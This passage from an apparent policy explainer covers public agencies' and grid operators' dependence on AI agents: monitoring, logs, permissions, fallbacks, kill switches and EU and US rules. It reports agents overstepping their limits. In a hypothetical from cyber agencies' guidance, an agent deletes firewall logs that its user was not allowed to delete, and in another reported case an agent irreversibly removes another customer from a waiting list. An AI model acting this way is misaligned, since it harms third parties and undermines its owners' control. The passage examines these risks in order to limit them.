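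Registers also miss agents that staff start without telling anyone. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends regularly comparing the register with the agents that are running. Any agent that isn't on the register should get no access.

An organisation can do this only if it can recognise an agent. Chan and colleagues propose *agent identifiers*, which are labels on what an agent produces or requests. When an agent contacts a website, for example, the label could be an extra line of data in the request. It could link to an "agent card" that lists who runs the agent, what it is for and which tools it can use. OpenAI has done part of this since 2025 by having its ChatGPT agent sign its requests so that websites can check where they came from.

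A benefits office could count these labels to find out whether a surge in claims came from agents, but its count would be too low. Someone who runs their own model can leave the label off, and the label is also lost when a person copies an agent's text into a form, which is how most AI-written requests reach governments now.

*Real-time monitoring* checks an agent's actions as they happen. It can pause an unusual action until the user confirms it, much as banks hold suspicious payments. Chan and colleagues think it works best for clear rules, such as a ban on using a certain tool. Monitoring would probably not have stopped Michigan's false fraud accusations, because the program that made them was following the agency's rules.

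*Activity logs* record what an agent received and did, so that investigators can work out what went wrong. In Michigan, such records cast doubt on testimony that an examiner had decided one claimant's case. Logs of AI agents are harder to use because they can be enormous and repetitive. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep their logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Robodebt ran for about four years, so an agency that deleted its logs after six months could not have reconstructed most of the cases.

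All this reduces privacy somewhat. The more agents do on people's behalf, the more their records reveal about those people. A benefits agent's log might include someone's illness, income and messages to a caseworker. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or the companies running agents could use such records for surveillance. They suggest collecting more detail only where the risk is higher, and limiting who can see it. For example, a regulator might get weekly totals, while an investigator would have to give a reason to open a named person's file.

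Measuring dependence on AI can affect privacy very little, because it mostly requires totals, such as how many claims an office could decide without AI. To correct a wrong decision about one person, however, the office needs the details of that person's case.

### Limiting the damage

An agent can do less harm if it has access only to what its task requires. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, uses automated tools to gather evidence for disability claims but leaves the decisions to staff. The joint guidance describes a made-up case of an agent with too much access. An organisation lets the agent change files across its computers so that it can install updates. An employee asks it to install a security update and "clean up" the firewall logs. The employee isn't allowed to delete the logs but the agent is, so it deletes them.

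An agent's permissions also tend to grow, because whenever it lacks access to something, staff have to do that step themselves, and it is tempting to grant the access permanently. The guidance therefore recommends granting temporary access for important actions and checking the agent's authority at every request.

Another option is to limit how much an agent can change at once. In RAND's simulated electricity market, limiting AI-enabled companies to small changes prevented the worst outcomes. A benefits office could let an agent alter a payment by at most 10% and send anything larger to a caseworker. But an agent that wrongly cut 100,000 payments by 9% would stay within that limit, so the office would also need a daily limit on the total change.

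US stock exchanges have a limit of this second kind. They stop trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls by 7% in a day, and they did so four times in March 2020. Traders can wait, but a grid operator can't pause the grid, so its limit has to hand control to something else, such as the older controller in the German factory.

In a staged rollout, an organisation introduces a system to a few users first and expands it only if nothing goes wrong. CrowdStrike adopted this approach for the type of file that caused its 2024 failure. It works well for faults that appear at once, but a wrong benefit decision may take a year to be discovered. A benefits office also has to keep its caseworkers until the last stage is over. If it dismisses half of them when half the claims have moved to the AI system, it will no longer have enough staff to go back.

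### Being able to recover

Many safety rules for AI agents assume that people are available to take over. The joint guidance advises organisations to set agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a human reviewer. The office in the earlier example received 10,000 cases a day and had 50 caseworkers, who together could decide 1,000 a day. If its agent were unsure about one case in ten, the referrals would take up all the caseworkers' time even on a normal day.

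Drills show whether a fallback still works. Netflix took them unusually far, writing a program that randomly switched off its own servers during working hours, which forced its engineers to build services that could survive the loss. A benefits office would have to be more careful with its claimants, but it could pick one branch at random each month and have the staff there work without AI for a day, though payments at that branch might be a little late.

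A drill will also make an office look better prepared than it is if managers announce it in advance, choose a quiet day and bring in their best people. And a one-day drill doesn't show how staff would cope with the backlog after ten days without AI.

Shutdown procedures need practice too. In August 2012, Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of faulty software. The firm had no written procedure for such an incident. Its engineers tried to stop the losses by removing new code from seven servers where it was working correctly, which set off the fault on those servers as well.

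The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, part of the Australian government's guidance for its own agencies, calls for kill switches and for *rollback*, which restores the last state known to be safe. However, some actions can't be undone. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to fulfil its user's request and then couldn't reverse the removal. A benefits agency can restore a deleted record from a copy, but doing so won't return the home of someone who was evicted because a payment stopped.

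### Is a fallback worth its cost?

Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of an outage that costs an office $2 million a day. The outage lasts ten days without a fallback and one day with it. The fallback then saves an expected

0.05 × $2 million × (10 − 1) = $0.9 million a year

If the fallback costs $1.2 million a year, the office is better off without it. But small changes to the assumptions reverse the answer.

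| Assumption | Expected saving a year | Worth $1.2 million? |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $0.9 million | No |
| One chance in ten that the yearly risk is really 40% | $1.53 million | Yes |
| Claimants lose another $1 million a day | $1.35 million | Yes |
| Staff are out of practice and need five days to recover | $0.5 million | No |

Nobody can know the yearly risk precisely for a new system, but this doesn't always matter. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the average is still 5%, so the expected saving is still $0.9 million. The uncertainty matters when the estimate could be much too low. In the second row, the office is 90% sure that the risk is 5% but sees a 10% chance that a hidden flaw makes it 40%. The average is then 8.5%, which is enough to justify the fallback.

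Ten years without an outage would be limited evidence that the risk is low. If the annual risk was equally likely to be 1% or 9% at the start, those ten years would make 1% more likely, but the average would fall only from 5% to 3.4%.

In the third row, an outage also harms people outside the office, such as claimants who have to borrow at high interest. Counting that harm, the fallback is worth its cost. But the office itself still saves only $0.9 million, less than the fallback costs, so it has a reason to cut the fallback. A finance ministry could solve this by contributing at least $0.3 million a year, or a law could require the fallback.

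The last row shows that drills save an expected $0.4 million a year if they keep the recovery time at one day instead of five. Without drills, the office could be paying $1.2 million for a fallback worth less than half that.

Ten offices could also share one reserve team and pay $120,000 each. That would be good value if their outages came at different times, but if all ten used the same supplier, an outage there would leave them all needing the team at once.

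### Being able to leave a supplier

A staffed fallback keeps an office running during an outage, but it may not be enough if a supplier raises its price or permanently withdraws its model. The office then needs an alternative to that supplier.

Some large buyers use several suppliers. In December 2022 the US Defense Department divided a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion between Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Smaller agencies could do something similar with AI models, but they would have to check what infrastructure the models run on. A model bought from Anthropic and another bought from Amazon might both run in the same Amazon data centres. A second supplier also has to be ready to take over. Sending it one claim in twenty throughout the year would keep the connection working and show whether its decisions were good enough.

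Portable data makes it easier to switch providers. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers the right to move their data to another provider. They normally have to give no more than two months' notice, and the move should take no more than 30 days. From January 2027, providers may not charge for the move. But even if an agency can take its case files with it, it may have spent years writing instructions for one model and learning where that model makes mistakes, and much of that work would be useless with another.

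A government can also run a model on its own computers. A supplier can't withdraw a model the government has already downloaded, and France's Albert, an AI service for civil servants, uses openly available models partly for this reason. But the government then has to buy the chips, employ the engineers and fix security problems itself, and it may have to accept a weaker model. Running its own computers also doesn't protect it against an accident like the data centre fire in Daejeon.

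A contract can require a supplier to give notice, say six months, before it withdraws a model. This protects the customer if the supplier changes its plans, but not if a government orders the supplier to act, as happened with Claude Fable 5.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act is a binding law that treats some uses of AI as *high-risk*. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, stop or reclaim them. For electricity, the Act covers only AI used as a *safety component* in running the supply.

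Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can override them and stop them safely. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to trained people with enough authority. Before a public body first uses such a system, it must also assess the effects on people's rights and set out what it will do if things go wrong, but this duty doesn't apply to critical infrastructure. The Act mentions backup plans as one way for suppliers to make a system robust. It doesn't require a benefits office to be able to decide claims without the system, so an office could comply even if it had hardly any caseworkers to take over when the system is stopped.

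The Act also leaves out some systems that an office could easily come to depend on. If a system only does narrow or preparatory work, such as collecting the documents for a claim, its supplier can usually declare that it isn't high-risk, unless the system builds profiles of people. The supplier can do this even if the system holds the only usable copy of the office's files. The supplier still has to register the exempt system, but a 2026 amendment removed the summary of the reasons for the exemption from the public entry, so outsiders will find the exemption harder to check.

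The same amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| System | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| New systems for benefits or critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
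| Public authorities' systems already in use by the new date | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

A benefits agency that starts using a system in November 2027 will have until August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly before then. A private power company may never have to comply for a system it already has, as long as the design stays the same. The European Union extends this treatment to later copies of the same type and model. It isn't clear how this would work for AI models that suppliers update every few weeks.

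The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that only improves performance or efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This exception could matter a great deal for dependence. The failure of a grid operator's forecasting tool probably endangers nobody if an older method is ready, but it might cause a blackout if the operator has let that method decay. The amendment doesn't specify whether regulators should take the fallback into account. The European Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were still in draft in July 2026, according to *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

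EU data protection law generally forbids decisions with legal effects that are made entirely by computer, but a national law can allow such decisions if it includes safeguards, such as a right to have a person review them.

### EU resilience law

Two EU directives deal more directly with keeping services running. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers organisations that governments identify as critical, which can include power companies and central government bodies. These organisations must assess their risks, including their reliance on other sectors, and take measures to recover from incidents, considering alternative supply chains as they do so. Governments had until July 2026 to identify them, and an organisation's duties begin ten months after it is notified, so many won't have to comply until 2027.

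The NIS2 Directive covers the security of computer systems in much the same sectors. It requires organisations to keep backups, have recovery plans and consider the weaknesses of each direct supplier. Neither directive covers how many caseworkers an office should keep or stops all of a country's agencies from choosing the same supplier. EU countries can decide whether NIS2 applies to local authorities, so the town office that pays housing benefit may not be covered.

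The EU's rules for electricity emergencies set more specific duties for transmission operators. Operators must have a backup control room in a different place, and the tools they need to restore the grid must keep working for at least 24 hours without outside power. An operator that needed an AI tool in a distant data centre to restart its grid would have trouble meeting the 24-hour requirement.

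### US rules for federal agencies

The White House budget office issued the main federal rules on agencies' AI use in two memoranda in April 2025. They apply stricter conditions to *high-impact* AI, which includes systems that are the principal basis for decisions about federal benefits. Agencies must test such a system before using it, monitor it, train the people who oversee it and give those affected a way to appeal. Where practicable, the system needs a fail-safe that limits serious harm. Agencies had a year to comply and are supposed to stop using systems that don't meet these conditions, though their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

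The second memorandum, on buying AI, directs agencies to guard against lock-in through contract terms on moving data and models and on passing knowledge to their own staff. This addresses dependence more directly than anything in the AI Act. But each agency manages only its own contracts, so all of them could still come to depend on the same company, even if each has excellent exit terms.

The memoranda bind federal agencies but don't give citizens a right to sue. They don't cover state agencies, which run unemployment insurance and many other benefits, so Michigan could build MiDAS again without violating them, though a later state law would be an obstacle.

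### North American grid standards

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation sets the most demanding rules on fallbacks. Its standards are mandatory in the US and much of Canada, and US fines can exceed $1 million a day. None of the rules described here was written for AI, but they would still apply to an operator that used it.

A transmission operator that loses its control centre must have backup functions fully working within two hours. It has to test this every year by running on the backup for at least two hours. The main and backup functions must not depend on each other, which would rule out having both rely on the same AI system to meet the standards. Certified operators must staff the control room, so a company couldn't replace the whole shift with an AI agent. Transmission operators also need a separate monitor that warns them if the alarm system fails, as one did in Ohio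 in 2003.

These standards protect each operator well but do less about failures that operators share. Two neighbouring operators could each have separate main and backup systems, and all four systems could contain the same flawed software. The standards require operators to consider security risks when they buy important equipment, but they don't limit how many may buy from one supplier.

### The cyber agencies' advice on agents

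The joint guidance on AI agents, which the six agencies published on 1 May 2026, is not binding, but in one respect it is stricter than any of these laws. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to critical systems. A government agency that followed this advice would not let an AI agent stop someone's benefits, and a grid operator would not let one switch its lines.

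The guidance also recommends that a human approve actions that are hard to reverse, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions these are. It advises organisations to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency until standards improve. It suggests they consider whether they could drop a repetitive task instead of automating it. Because the guidance is about security, it doesn't discuss how many staff an organisation should keep or what to do if a supplier withdraws.

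Advice can still have legal consequences. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), written for the law firm's clients, advises organisations to keep "defensible records" of how they reduce the risks. If an AI agent caused serious harm, a court might ask why its owner had ignored the advice of six government agencies.

| Rules | Binding? | Fallback | Supplier concentration | Human intervention |
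|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, mostly from December 2027 | Backup plans mentioned as an option | Nothing | People must be able to override and stop the system |
| EU resilience directives | Yes | Recovery plans | Each organisation considers its own suppliers | Nothing specific |
| US memoranda | On federal agencies | Fail-safe where practicable | Contract terms against lock-in | Oversight and appeals |
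| North American grid standards | Yes | Backup within two hours, with yearly tests | Backup must be independent, but operators can share suppliers | Certified operators |
| Joint guidance | No | Rollback and partial operation | Checks on outside components | Approval of high-impact actions |

### Should governments supervise AI suppliers directly?

The EU has gone further in finance. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts. They must test important systems every year and have a plan for leaving each supplier that supports a critical function. Before signing a contract with such a supplier, they must also consider whether it would make them too dependent on one company.

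EU supervisors use the registers to identify suppliers that the whole financial system relies on. In November 2025 they named 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The supervisors can inspect these companies, demand information and recommend changes. A company that withholds information can face daily fines of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. A company may reject a recommendation if it explains why, but national authorities can then, as a last resort, order banks to stop using its services.

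The best argument for extending this supervision to public services and electricity is that no single agency can see or fix the problem. A town that buys an AI system doesn't know how many other towns rely on the same model, and it is too small a customer to demand changes from a company like Microsoft. A supervisor would have both the information and the influence, and it could fine the supplier instead of the agency.

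Supervising suppliers would take time and money, and could delay improvements for claimants. It could also strengthen the large companies whose power it is meant to check. They can afford a department to deal with supervisors, while a small company might avoid the public sector altogether. Agencies might also take official supervision as a sign that a supplier is safe and buy even more from it.

There is little evidence yet on which effect is larger, because the first suppliers came under supervision less than a year ago. Supervision also would not prevent Washington from ordering a US company to cut off foreign customers, however often European officials inspected it.

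Governments could start with the registers and exit plans and decide about supervision later. Each essential service would report which models and cloud companies it uses, how long it could manage without them and when it last tried to. Most of the work would fall on agencies and utilities, so small suppliers would have less reason to leave the market. Nobody has yet counted how many services depend on the same companies. If most of a country's benefit payments turned out to depend on the same two or three, the case for supervising those companies would be much stronger than it is now.
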